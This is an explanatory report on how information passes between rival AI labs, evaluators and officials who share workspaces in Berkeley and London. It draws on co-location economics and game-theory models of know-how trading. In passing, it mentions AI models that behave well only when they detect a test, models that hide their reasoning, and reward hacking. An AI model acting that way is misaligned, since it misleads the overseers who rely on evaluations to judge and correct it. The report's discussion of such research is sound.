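# How information moves when researchers from rival AI labs and government staff share a workspace

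## Who shares these workspaces, and what do they know that others want?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can fail or cause serious harm, and how to prevent it. Many people in the field work at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Others work for nonprofits that test those companies' models, for universities, or for government bodies. The labs compete for customers and staff, and the testers have to judge the labs from outside, but some people from all of these groups work in the same buildings. A few organisations in Berkeley, California, and in London run shared workspaces for the field, which people from several organisations use regularly.

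Co-location, which means working in the same place as people from other organisations, takes two forms. In a neutral hub, a host that builds no frontier models allocates the desks, and the people who use them still owe duties to employers elsewhere. Nobody in a hub has a right to see anyone else's systems, so information passes only when someone chooses to talk or talks without thinking. In the other form, an outside evaluator, called an embedded assessor, works inside one lab with access to its internal systems or staff. The assessor is there to see things the lab keeps from the public, on terms the two sides agree beforehand. Outside assessors have worked this way since 2026. Hubs are older and much less formal, and most public information about them comes from their own web pages and job advertisements, plus a few candid posts by people who ran or used them.

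### The hubs in Berkeley and London

Constellation has the fullest public record. *Site Operations Lead*, a Constellation job advertisement that has since closed, describes a workspace that spans four floors of an office building in downtown Berkeley and hosts over 100 people a week. *Events Coordinator*, a more recent advertisement, gives the figure as over 200, from dozens of organisations in nonprofits, academia, industry and government, with hundreds of other researchers coming for shorter visits each year. These are Constellation's own counts, written to attract applicants, and neither advertisement breaks them down by employer, so they don't show how many lab employees are there on a given day.

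According to Constellation's *Finding, connecting, and supporting top talent in AI safety*, the host reserves ongoing access for established individuals and organisations whose work fits its mission. It also takes short-term visitors, including professionals from other industries who might move into the field. The published terms are most specific for visiting fellows. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* brings in researchers from AI companies, governments, nonprofits, universities and think tanks for three to six months to continue their existing work. Constellation pays for housing, travel and meals but offers no stipend. Fellows can enter the building at any hour, and Constellation expects them there at least three days a week on average. It sets no compulsory activities and relies on weekday lunches and dinners to get people talking about research.

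Constellation leaves those conversations only partly to chance. Another of its job advertisements, *Program Manager, Hosting*, lists arranging useful introductions among the duties, and the organisation also expects staff to design its meals and shared Slack (a workplace messaging service). More than 100 visiting fellows came in 2024.

Workspace staff also have ties to several organisations. At Constellation, one research programmes team supports the organisation's own Astra Fellowship and the fellowships of two direct rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. Peter Wallich, who co-leads that team, came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. According to *Peter Wallich*, a short MIT profile, he had dealt with frontier labs over their voluntary commitments as a civil servant. Such a career is not improper, but people in jobs like this learn a good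 deal about several organisations at once, wherever they work.

FAR Labs, also in downtown Berkeley, belongs to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI* lists its amenities as desks, daily lunch and dinner, seminars, an event room for 50 people and single-person call booths. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and fees for longer memberships cover the workspace's running costs. The document gives no attendance figure and names no tenants.

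The London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA, opened in September 2023. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues listed among its tenants Apollo Research, a small organisation that partners with the UK institute, and several training programmes for new researchers. They also listed remote workers with ties to various universities and companies, including Anthropic. London appealed to the founders partly because all the major labs have offices there and policymakers are within half an hour. LISA relies on an advisory board from its member organisations to decide who gets in, so existing tenants have some say over who works near them.

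In that announcement, Fox and colleagues mentioned security concerns about certain research conversations among the faults of ordinary offices. They presumably expected people to speak more freely where everyone in earshot belonged to the field. That expectation has some merit, but a stranger in a commercial co-working space probably wouldn't understand a remark about a training run, whereas the person at the next desk in a hub would understand it at once and may work for a competitor.

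The hubs also have some ties to each other. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Adam Gleave of FAR.AI as a trustee of LISA's charity.

### One day at Constellation

Constellation hosted Unsupervised Learning 2.0, an invitation-only day for researchers from frontier AI companies and some independent organisations. Of the sixteen speakers on the schedule, five came from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, and one each from Google DeepMind, xAI and Thinking Machines, a younger AI company. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and two from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on reducing the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI was the only speaker from a government.

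Eleven of the sixteen worked for AI companies with reason to watch each other. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic shared a session on what the "spec", the document that sets out how a model should behave, should be for very capable models. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had a slot on reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect its training reward by cheating, and on the misalignment that follows when this happens in production training, which produces the models customers use. Stewart Slocum was listed under xAI, with a note that the work was done at Anthropic. Researchers in this field change employers and take what they remember with them, even when the labs don't share a workspace.

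The talks filled only part of the day. Doors opened at nine for breakfast and co-working, the first talks began at 11:30, and every session was optional. The hosts kept time free for one-to-one meetings and invited people to stay after dinner for as long as they liked. A speaker can show slides to an employer's lawyers beforehand, but no one reviews what people say over dinner.

Lab employees describe learning things this way. In a testimonial in Constellation's *Bringing experts together to accelerate breakthroughs in AI safety*, Sam Marks of Anthropic called conversations there an essential part of how he formed his views on which threats matter and what to work on. Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind told Constellation that he had learned there about ideas that later became highly influential. Both men describe early access to ideas and to other people's judgement. Constellation chose these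 quotations for its own website, so they are not a representative sample, and nobody would mention learning a rival's release plans in a testimonial.

### Findings, hints and secrets

In this report, a safety finding is a result about how a model can fail or cause harm, or how to prevent it. A capability hint is a remark or signal that reveals what an unreleased model can do or how it was built. Confidential information is information its holder has a contractual or legal duty not to disclose.

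A hypothetical lunch shows how one answer can reveal a safety finding, a model's capabilities and a release date. A researcher from one lab has lunch with a researcher from a rival, an evaluator from a nonprofit and a visitor from a government institute. Someone asks the first researcher how her week has gone, and she says her team has caught a model behaving well only when it detects a test. Although her contract forbids her to mention release dates, she adds that the effect is much stronger in the new model, which can work alone for a week, and that its release has therefore slipped to March.

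The behaviour under test is the safety finding. The evaluator badly wants it because, if models can recognise her tests, her past results may mean less than she thought. The rival also wants it because his company's model may have the same flaw. The week of unattended work is a capability hint. From it, the rival learns that a competitor has reached a level his own lab may still be unsure is possible, and the official learns what the institute should prepare to test. The March date is confidential information that has little scientific interest but would be very useful to anyone planning a competing launch.

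She cannot share the whole finding without revealing that a newer model exists and something of how it compares. The effect is stronger in that model, which is arguably the most important part of the finding because it suggests that the problem grows as models improve. Hubinger's topic presents the same difficulty, since an account of what goes wrong in a lab's production training is also partly an account of that training. But he had a scheduled slot and could choose his words in advance, which people talking at lunch cannot do.

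The terms also overlap by definition. "Safety finding" and "capability hint" describe what a remark is about, while "confidential information" is anything the speaker has a duty to keep private. An unpublished safety finding can be confidential, and a capability hint may break no duty, as when a researcher just looks unimpressed by a rival's announcement.

### Which officials are in the room

The visitor at that lunch came from a safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and gives advice but usually can't punish a company. A regulator can compel information or impose penalties. The American institute, for example, grew out of a voluntary arrangement. According to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the institute was at first mainly meant to design and run the tests in a set of commitments that the Biden administration had already negotiated with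 the companies.

A lab researcher risks much more by speaking carelessly to a regulator's employee than to someone from an institute that depends on voluntary access. The institute needs the labs' goodwill, and a careless remark to its staff may embarrass her employer or prompt an awkward question. The same remark to a regulator's employee could start an inquiry that her company has no right to refuse. But an institute can pass what it hears to other parts of government, so talking to its staff still carries some risk.

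The officials known to use the hubs work for government AI institutes rather than regulators. The clearest evidence is that the programme lists Pfau, a UK AISI researcher, as due to speak for a day, which is less access than having a desk there. Constellation says that its visiting fellows include people from governments but doesn't say which agencies they come from. It also runs a Senior Briefings Program, which brings senior decision-makers to the building to learn about risks from AI, but it doesn't name them. A regulator's staff could be among these visitors, though nothing in Constellation's descriptions of its programmes shows that they are.

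### What the hubs publish about their rules

The hubs are fairly open about admission, price and length of stay, but they say almost nothing about what a person may repeat after leaving the building. There is no confidentiality rule in Constellation's pages on hosting, the Visiting Fellowship and Unsupervised Learning 2.0, in FAR.AI's account of FAR Labs, or in LISA's launch announcement. LISA's *Membership overview* describes the cohesive, research-focused office the London hub wants to be. An earlier version divided members into affiliates, visitors, residents and organisations, categories that determine who belongs.

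Unpublished rules may well exist, though outsiders have no way to tell. Constellation's hosting staff onboard newcomers and offboard people who leave, and either process would be a natural time to have them sign an agreement or to give them a warning.

Publishing a rule is not hard, and others nearby do it. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), a gathering of about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers under a UC Berkeley research centre, announced that its discussions would follow the Chatham House Rule. Under that rule, people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or whom that person works for. At the invented lunch, the rival could take the finding and the hint back to his office as long as he didn't reveal the source. Few labs can train such a model, so his colleagues would probably guess the source anyway, and the rule would not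 change her obligations under her contract.

Where a hub has no common rule, people follow their employers' rules, which differ. A lab employee has an employment contract, a civil servant has official duties, and METR has its own confidentiality rules for what labs tell it. People at the same table may therefore have different obligations and be unsure what the others have promised.

### Complaints from people who ran and used the hubs

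The most candid account of running a hub is about an office in Berkeley that closed in March 2023. Lightcone, the group behind the discussion site LessWrong, opened it in August 2021 for people working on threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone's staff guessed that 500 to 600 people had used the office in total. FAR.AI had its main office there.

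In explaining why the office closed, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone said he had lost trust in the community it served, especially after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and feared that helping this community grow was also speeding up the AI labs. Leaks were not among the stated reasons, but some of what he and his colleague Ben Pace wrote bears on who hears what. Pace said that over the last year admission had depended mainly on whether a person or organisation had good standing in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Habryka, who had founded Lightcone, thought that its arrival and Constellation's had made the area's inner-circle dynamics a lot worse. He regretted giving in to pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward. If hubs do speed up the exchange of ideas,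 people the host turns away fall further behind.

Pace also doubted how much exchange there had been. He thought few new projects came out of collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. Constellation, however, says some papers exist only because their authors met in its building. Neither gives a count, and the two statements concern different places and years, so they don't directly contradict each other. I would give Pace's slightly more weight, but only because it ran against his own project's interest.

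The replies to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* were mixed. One person who had been there for a summer training programme estimated that talking to so many researchers had made them learn more than three times faster. Another wrote that Berkeley has a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, and that people feel they must adopt certain views to operate in it, which is why some report thinking better elsewhere. Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a venue that charges for most things and has 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas the old office had given 100 or more people near-permanent access. In Lightcone's experience, charging reduced the social incentive to be sycophantic.

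Anonymous critics raised a similar worry in 2023 about Constellation, which Redwood Research ran at the time. They said about ten people, half of them members, had described pressure to conform or to defer to funders and senior figures, including in conversations at lunch. An employee of the evaluator that later became METR replied that she felt very comfortable there and had never felt a need to defer. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to the critics, granted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowers but said accusations of this sort are obviously open to abuse. The objection has some force, since readers can't check who the ten people were or what happened to them. But *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of first-hand vignettes from the Berkeley community, includes several about self-censorship at work and in social life, though its compiler did not know how representative they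 were.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that supplied most of Redwood's money and is now called Coefficient Giving, had many staff working from Constellation. The critics argued that Redwood therefore had little need to publish to show its main funder what it was doing, and that a significant share of its research had never reached anyone outside. They acknowledged other reasons for not publishing, chiefly the time it takes to write up results. If they were right about the funder, sharing a building had partly replaced publishing papers, and researchers who didn't work there could neither use the results nor check them.

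## Does working near people from other firms change what you learn?

Pace and Constellation gave only impressions of how much a shared building achieves, but economists have measured this elsewhere, including in a coworking hub for start-ups and on a university campus. They found that people learn from neighbours in other organisations, although in the coworking hub the effect was small and reached only a few doors down the corridor.

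Research on the question goes back to Thomas Allen's *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1984, first published in 1977), a book about how engineers in research laboratories get technical information. Allen found that the likelihood of two engineers regularly discussing technical matters fell sharply over the first few tens of metres between their desks and changed little beyond that. He also described the "gatekeeper", a person who links an organisation to the outside world.

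A pattern like Allen's can't prove that distance stops people talking, because people who expect to work together often ask for offices near each other. Later researchers therefore looked for places where seating didn't depend on the occupants' wishes.

### Twenty metres, or thirty with a kitchen

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied one of the largest technology coworking hubs in the United States, a five-floor building with 207 rooms. Between August 2014 and January 2017, 251 start-ups rented offices there. About a third left each year, and the managers gave each empty room to a firm from a waiting list, so the start-ups had little say over their neighbours. The list favoured technology firms and local firms, but firms in nearby rooms were no more alike in industry or type of customer than firms further apart.

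To find out what the start-ups learned from each other, the researchers used data from a commercial service that tracks which of more than 25,000 web technologies a site uses and when each one appears. A start-up that wanted a tool for catching errors, for example, could choose between Rollbar, Bugsnag and Honeybadger, whose drawbacks may become clear only after a firm starts using them. The researchers counted a possible transfer of knowledge whenever a start-up adopted a technology that was new to it and that another firm on its floor already used.

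This happened at least once in 53% of the 10,840 pairs studied, and much of it would have happened anyway, since popular tools spread everywhere. The probability rose by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly one nearby pair in forty, if the walk between two rooms was 20 metres or less. Start-ups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor had no more influence on each other than start-ups on different floors. When the researchers assigned closeness at random in 1,000 simulations, only two produced an effect as large as the real one.

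Shared areas slightly extended the range of influence between start-ups. Those 21 to 30 metres apart influenced each other only when the walk between their rooms went through a kitchen, the area by the lifts or an open seating area.

The hub also held a lunch every Friday that drew about 250 people, and its staff recorded the order in which they arrived. Start-ups within 20 metres of each other went to more of the same lunches and were more likely to arrive close together. Pairs that shared more lunches also adopted more of each other's technologies, even after Roche and colleagues allowed for the distance between their rooms. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of rooms because nobody assigned people to lunches. Two founders who already got on well may have eaten together and swapped advice for that reason.

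If the same pattern holds in Constellation's four-floor workspace, teams on different floors will learn little from each other unless something brings them together, and the daily lunches and dinners may matter more than who gets which desk.

### Laboratories that had to move

People adopt a neighbour's software tool quickly, but joint research takes much longer to start. The best evidence on joint research comes from Jussieu, a science campus in Paris built with a great deal of asbestos. The French government banned asbestos from public buildings in 1996. Starting in 1997, a separate public body cleared it from the campus in stages, often moving laboratories at short notice and giving them little say over where they went.

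*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used these moves to compare the same pairs of labs before and after they began sharing a building. The data covered 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010 and about 35,800 pairs of labs. The moves brought 383 pairs together and separated 248.

Catalini found that sharing a building made two labs about 3.5 times more likely to publish together in a given year. The multiple is large partly because only 0.4% of pairs published together in an average year. Sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points, and the increase took two years or more to appear. Among labs whose floor was known, the effect was roughly twice as large for those on the same floor.

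Neighbours might work together more for at least two reasons. They find out about each other, which lowers what economists call search costs, and they can meet and coordinate more easily once a project is under way. If easier coordination explained most of the increase, joint work should have dropped when the asbestos removal separated neighbouring labs. Catalini found no significant drop, which suggests that the main obstacle had been finding a suitable partner.

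The increase also came mainly from pairs of labs whose earlier papers had little in common. Pairs that already used similar keywords or cited the same work showed no clear increase, presumably because they knew of each other from journals and conferences. These estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two groups may not be real.

An experiment that Catalini cites supports the same explanation. Boudreau and colleagues put randomly chosen scientists from one university in a room together for 90 minutes to share information. Scientists who had been in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together afterward. This suggests that an event like Constellation's invitation-only day could start collaborations between people who never share an office.

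Neighbouring labs at Jussieu also came to read more of the same work. After five or more years in the same building, two labs were 20% more similar in the work they cited, even when Catalini excluded their joint papers. After labs were separated, their reading became less similar, although they continued to write papers together. A lab that withdrew its staff from a hub would probably keep many of the working relationships formed there, but gradually lose touch with what others in the building were reading and thinking about.

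Overall, the share of work that labs did with other labs on campus fell during the moves, and labs did more research on their own. Catalini suggests the labs may have ended up with worse neighbours than they would have picked. A hub that chooses its members for their common interests might avoid this, although the Jussieu results suggest that people with very similar interests gain least from sharing a building.

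Catalini's evidence is limited to one campus and to collaborations that led to a publication. The moves were also not strictly random, but joint work did not start rising before the labs moved, as it would have if they had arranged to sit near partners they already had in mind.

### Running into people elsewhere

People from different firms also meet in cafés, at school gates and at the gym. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, tried to measure how much knowledge passes this way in Silicon Valley. They used smartphone location data from September 2016 to November 2017 to identify about 51,500 people who worked at offices of firms that file patents. They counted a "meeting" whenever two people from different buildings spent at least ten minutes in the same square, about 150 metres across, during the same half-hour. This definition is very loose, so many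 of the meetings must have been between strangers who were in the same shopping centre.

They measured knowledge using patent citations, which are references in a patent application to earlier inventions. American law requires applicants to list the relevant earlier work they know about, so a citation is some evidence that the inventor knew of the earlier invention.

Cause could easily run the other way, since an engineer who reads a useful patent may invite its inventor for coffee. Atkin and colleagues dealt with this by studying the neighbours of each pair of firms. Suppose a medical equipment designer has offices next to one firm and a catering company is next to the other. If staff from those two businesses keep turning up in the same places, the reason is probably the location of restaurants, homes and roads. The same geography will also bring together people from the two original firms,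 whether or not they care about each other's patents. The researchers used only neighbours whose industries had no history of citing or supplying each other, and only encounters more than 5 kilometres from either firm's office. This let them estimate the effect of the extra meetings that geography alone would produce.

They estimate that a quarter fewer meetings would mean about 8% fewer citations. The result was much the same whether they used encounters during working hours or at nights and weekends. They took this as a sign that they were measuring the effect of chance meetings rather than planned ones, because a café's location should affect planned meetings mostly during the working day. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since the phone data can't show which meetings people had planned. The researchers suspect that most useful chance meetings are between people who already know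 each other, such as former classmates who meet in a queue.

The effect was no weaker for firms more than 5 kilometres apart. This fits the 20-metre limit in the coworking hub if distance matters mainly because it changes how often people meet. People in an office building meet in corridors and kitchens near their own rooms, but across a region they meet wherever they eat, shop or take their children. A lab that kept its staff out of Berkeley's hubs would therefore prevent only some of their chance contact with people from other labs.

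Atkin and colleagues also used their results to estimate the effects of working from home. If a quarter of office workers in Silicon Valley did so, meetings would fall by about 17% and citations by 5.2%. If half did, citations would fall by 11.8%. These rough estimates assume that people don't move away or make a special effort to see each other. The first scenario is close to what happened nationally. Roche and colleagues report that Americans worked 28.1% of their days from home by 2023, up from 4.7% in 2020.

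More recent work on the pandemic gives some support to these estimates. *Are Cities Losing Innovation Advantages?* (Gaetani, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on all US patent applications. Densely populated places normally produce more than their share of novel inventions, but this advantage was 18.5% to 22.9% smaller in 2020 and 2021 than before the pandemic. Gaetani and colleagues describe the decline as temporary. Phone data suggested that a drop in local interactions explained a significant part of it. Because the pandemic also disrupted much else, this is weaker evidence about the effect of meetings than a study designed to isolate that effect.

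### How a desk turns into an answer

Suppose an evaluator from a nonprofit takes a desk two doors away from a lab researcher she has never met. They start running into each other at the coffee machine. After a few conversations, she knows roughly what he works on, and he knows that she has spent a year building tests for deceptive behaviour. Neither would have found this out from a staff page. The Jussieu results suggest that learning who knows what matters most for starting joint work.

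Asking a stranger a question means finding the right person, writing a careful email and perhaps looking ignorant. These obstacles, which economists call initiation costs, nearly disappear when the right person is already in the room.

In the coworking study, closeness mattered for kinds of web technology with more than 14 products to choose from, and for kinds that were new to the firm. It had no effect where there were only a few options. People seem to rely on neighbours' judgement about which option is worth the trouble, because that is hard to get from a product page.

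Trust may come last. A person who has eaten lunch with someone thirty times is more likely to admit that an experiment failed, or to say what they really think of a published result. Roche and colleagues list trust among the possible reasons for their findings. The best support they cite is a 1950 study in which Festinger and colleagues found that distances of 22 to 88 feet largely determined which neighbours in a housing community became friends. Roche and colleagues did not measure trust themselves, and neither did Catalini or Atkin and colleagues. People who trust each other probably also say more than they should, though none of these researchers tested that.

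This sequence explains how a researcher comes to ask a competitor a question. The competitor may answer partly because engineers often trade know-how, expecting something in return. The answer may then spread beyond the two of them. If the researcher who asked is one of Allen's gatekeepers, his whole team may hear it that afternoon.

### Rivals and secrets

Roche and colleagues made one comparison that bears on rivalry. Being within 20 metres raised the probability of taking up a neighbour's technology by 3.7 percentage points for start-ups in different product markets, but by only about 1.4 points for those in the same market. Competitors may share less with each other, but the difference alone doesn't establish this.

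The comparison can't support that conclusion, because it defines a shared market very broadly. Two firms counted as being in the same market if they were in the same industry or had the same type of customer. In nearly half of all pairs, both firms sold to other businesses, so a payroll company and a security company could count as sharing a market. Similar firms may also have had less to teach each other. Closeness added only about 0.4 points among pairs whose websites already used much of the same technology, compared with 3.1 points among other pairs. Firms that were reluctant to help a competitor and firms that had nothing new to tell each other would both produce this pattern.

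The Silicon Valley results suggest that knowledge passes between firms in related fields. Much of the effect came from firms whose inventors cite, or are cited by, other inventors in the area. Some of those firms presumably compete, but the group also includes partners, suppliers and companies that use similar technology for different products, so the results don't show how direct rivals behave. Studies of research consortia such as SEMATECH, in which American chipmakers worked together, do cover rivals, but consortium members agree in advance to do some of their research jointly.

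Secrecy is a bigger problem for the comparison with AI labs. All three main studies measured things that are public or soon become public. An outside company could see which technologies a start-up's website used, the Jussieu labs published their joint papers, and patent offices publish the inventions that patents cite. If a founder had told a neighbour about a confidential deal, or an engineer had described an unreleased chip over a drink, the data would probably not show it. The studies are evidence that neighbours pass on useful knowledge, but they give no estimate of how often neighbours share secrets.

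Leaks could be more or less common than the measured effects suggest. They could be more common because a hint about a model's capabilities can pass in one sentence between people who have just met, while a joint paper takes years. But a lab researcher who mentions a training run may be breaking a contract and helping a competitor, while a start-up founder risks almost nothing by recommending an error tracker, and this could make leaks less common. No study here compares these two influences, so it would be a mistake to apply the 2.5-point figure or the factor of 3.5 to an AI hub.

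Sharing a workspace may do little for joint research between AI safety researchers at different labs, because they already tend to read the same papers and attend the same events. They are similar in this way to the Jussieu labs that gained little from becoming neighbours. That would fit Pace's doubts about Lightcone's office. Officials and people from other fields know less about who does what, so they probably gain more from sharing the space.

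Published papers show what a lab was doing some months ago, so two researchers can know each other's published work thoroughly without knowing what the other is doing this week. Even if a hub leads to few new collaborations between established researchers, they may still learn a good deal there about each other's current work, which is the information their employers are most likely to want kept private.

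The studies of neighbouring firms suggest that an embedded assessor who works for months within 20 metres of a lab's staff, and shares their kitchen, will pick up things that nobody thought to put in the access agreement. The studies can't predict what assessors will learn through their official access to the lab.

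## Why would rivals tell each other anything?

In the 1980s, engineers at American steel companies regularly gave competitors technical help, and their top managers generally knew and approved. Two studies of these engineers give the best evidence on why people help rivals. A simple calculation based on the same reasoning suggests when AI researchers might help theirs.

### What the steel engineers traded

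In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988, the book version of a 1987 article), Eric von Hippel studied minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He interviewed managers at the four largest American producers, six others chosen at random, and Quanex. Managers at all the firms except Quanex, which people in the industry had described as an exception, said their staff routinely traded know-how with other companies, sometimes with direct rivals. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

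An engineer with a problem would typically phone someone he had met at a conference. The person he called refused if the answer was vital to his own firm. If it was only useful, he helped when the caller seemed likely to know something worth having later, and the caller then owed him a favour. Nobody kept accounts, but the managers were clear that they were trading information, not giving it away. Bayou Steel said, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows." Quanex told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, and that secrecy was normal among the specialty steel producers it saw as its real competitors.

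Von Hippel argued that rivals trade know-how because most of it isn't worth keeping secret. A competent rival could work it out with enough time and money, so secrecy brings little advantage, while an answer from someone else saves real work. When secrecy becomes more valuable, the trading should stop. Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they swapped most know-how freely, stopped when an important government contract was coming up, and started again after it was awarded. Researchers at AI labs may well stop sharing in the same way in the weeks before a release.

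Von Hippel relied only on managers' own accounts of what they traded. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, the working-paper version of a 1991 article, surveyed technical managers in the specialty steel and minimill industry and got 294 usable replies, a response rate of 66%. Of the respondents, 83% had given technical information to a colleague at another steel firm in the previous year. Schrader asked half the managers about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused, so he could compare actual decisions instead of relying on general accounts of how managers behave.

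Managers were less likely to answer if the person asking worked for a direct competitor, or if the information was important to their own firm or hard to get elsewhere. They were more likely to answer someone knowledgeable, and the strongest predictor was whether they expected help in return later. Even so, about 29% of the answers went to likely competitors. Friendship had no clear effect on whether they answered, although Schrader thought it might affect whom people ask. If AI researchers are similar, eating together may lead them to ask each other more questions without making them much less careful about the answers.

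By industry custom, people who received information were also not supposed to pass it to a third firm, though they could say who had it. News of anyone who didn't cooperate spread quickly. Managers at firms that traded information rated their companies' performance somewhat higher, but this doesn't show that trading helped, since successful firms may attract more partners.

### One finding a month

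Suppose two labs each have one safety finding a month, which they can share or withhold. A finding is worth *b* to the lab that receives it, and the lab that shares it loses an advantage worth *c*. Each lab can see whether the other has shared, and if either withholds a finding, the exchange ends for good. For now, we treat each lab as a single person.

This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one month a lab does better by withholding, whatever the other does, but if *b* is larger than *c*, both do better when both share. Von Hippel used the same game and concluded that trading usually pays in the long run under that condition. The labs must also give enough weight to the future. δ is the weight a lab places on next month compared with this one, ranging from 0 if next month counts for nothing to nearly 1 if it counts almost as much.

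If both labs keep sharing, each gains *b* − *c* every month, which is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) today. A lab that withholds gets *b* this month, since the other lab has still shared, and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore lasts when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, a lab gains 3 every month if it keeps sharing, or 4 once if it withholds. Sharing is worth more if the lab gives next month more than 1/4 the weight of this one. A lab that gives next month half the weight values continued sharing at 6, which is more than 4, so it shares.

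If the finding also carries a hint about capabilities, the cost of sharing it might rise to 3. Sharing then brings only 1 a month, withholding still brings 4, and the threshold rises to 3/4. The same lab now values continued sharing at 2, so it withholds the finding, even though its rival needs it as much as before. The hint would probably be worth something to the rival too. If it adds 2 to both the benefit and the cost, the threshold is 3/6, or 1/2, still double the original.

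Co-location can raise δ by making next month's exchange more likely to happen. Suppose a lab values next month at 0.9 of this one, the two sides have an even chance of meeting again, and a missed month ends the exchange. Then δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is high enough for the labs to share the plain finding but not the one with the hint. If sharing a building raises the chance of meeting to 0.95, δ rises to about 0.86 and the labs share both. These numbers are invented, but they show how a hub could lead people to share what their employers most want to protect.

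A shared building also makes reputations more visible. If people there talk about who is helpful, as the steel managers did, a researcher who withholds information from one person may find that the next person refuses to share with her. She can therefore have a reason to share even with someone she doesn't expect to see again.

### Where the example breaks down

The steel engineers tried the advice they were given, so they could soon tell whether it was good. An AI researcher usually can't tell that a rival found something in March and kept quiet about it. If withholding is detected with probability *d*, the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + *d*(*b* − *c*)). With a one-in-four chance of detection, it rises from 0.25 to about 0.57 for the plain finding and from 0.75 to about 0.92 for the one with the hint. The hub's δ of 0.86 is then no longer high enough for the second.

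In economic theory, competitors can have a reason to be honest even when nobody can catch a lie. If two competitors take turns improving an idea, and each can think of the next step only after hearing the last one truthfully, anyone who misleads the other loses the improvement that would have come back. In a simple version of this model, the conversation continues as long as *p* × β is at least θ, where *p* is the chance that the listener thinks of a next step, β is the value of each step relative to the one before, and θ is the share of customers the two compete for. With *p* = 0.5 and β = 0.95, they keep talking if they compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers. Labs that sell similar chatbots and coding tools to the same businesses could easily be above that.

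The same model predicts that the best ideas spread least. Explaining a well-developed idea to a new person gives away every step so far in return for perhaps one more, while sharing a rough idea gives away little. In a hub, half-formed thoughts might reach everyone while the most valuable results stay with the few people who worked them out.

Rivals also share information because the employee who talks doesn't bear the firm's full loss. In von Hippel's study, only one minimill could roll a particular shape of steel, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, and its sales department was furious. If sharing a finding causes an AI lab a loss of 3 and the researcher feels only a third of it, her own loss is 1. She will share the finding if δ is at least 1/4, while her employer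 would want δ to be at least 3/4.

A researcher who fears dismissal may also keep quiet about a result her lab would gladly have shared. Von Hippel pointed out that engineers may help people at other firms partly to become more employable there, but that nobody wants to hire someone who betrays secrets. A safety researcher may want a dangerous flaw fixed everywhere and expect nothing in return, a motive the formula leaves out. Schrader found that steel managers mostly did what they thought was in their firms' interests, but he expected different patterns in industries where people often change jobs, and AI researchers often do.

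Many managers don't trust staff to make these judgements alone. *"Managed" informal information trading* (von Hippel and Schrader, 1996) reports that managers feared losses from trading without oversight or records. The paper studies the "oil scout" system in oil exploration as a managed form of such trading.

The formula also leaves out everyone except the two labs. When a rival fixes a dangerous flaw, its users and the wider public benefit, but neither lab counts that benefit in *b*. Labs may therefore withhold findings that the public would want them to share. A hint can also put the public at greater risk if it makes a rival hurry.

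### When a finding reveals a capability

Steel managers seem to have been fairly willing to share safety information. Schrader grouped information that helped firms meet safety and environmental rules with other matters of low competitive importance, such as maintenance. Managers were more willing to share such information, although the result was statistically significant only when he filled in missing answers with estimates. Von Hippel also suggested that rivals might gain by spreading information about hazards, such as dioxin in the chemical industry. A chemical company can warn others about dioxin without revealing much about how good its products are.

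AI labs often can't warn others about a hazard without revealing what their models can do, because the hazard may be the capability itself. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped people who had to repair that software, but every competitor also learned from it that such a model existed. Anthropic could leave out how it had trained the model, but it could hardly describe the danger without revealing the model's abilities.

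Sharing research on preventing harm can also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that advances in safety can make a system more capable or more suitable for deployment. The paper is about rival countries, but a lab whose model is too unreliable to sell would gain commercially from a competitor's method for making models more reliable.

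Even a question can reveal something. A steel engineer judged how much a caller knew partly by how subtle his questions were. A researcher who asks a rival how to stop a model from hiding its reasoning during week-long tasks gives the same hint as the researcher in the invented lunch example.

Labs can limit what they reveal to rivals by choosing what they study together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a collaboration that year in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Competitors could already use those models, so the results gave away less than tests of unreleased ones would have. But this approach leaves out flaws in the newest models, and those flaws may be the most serious.

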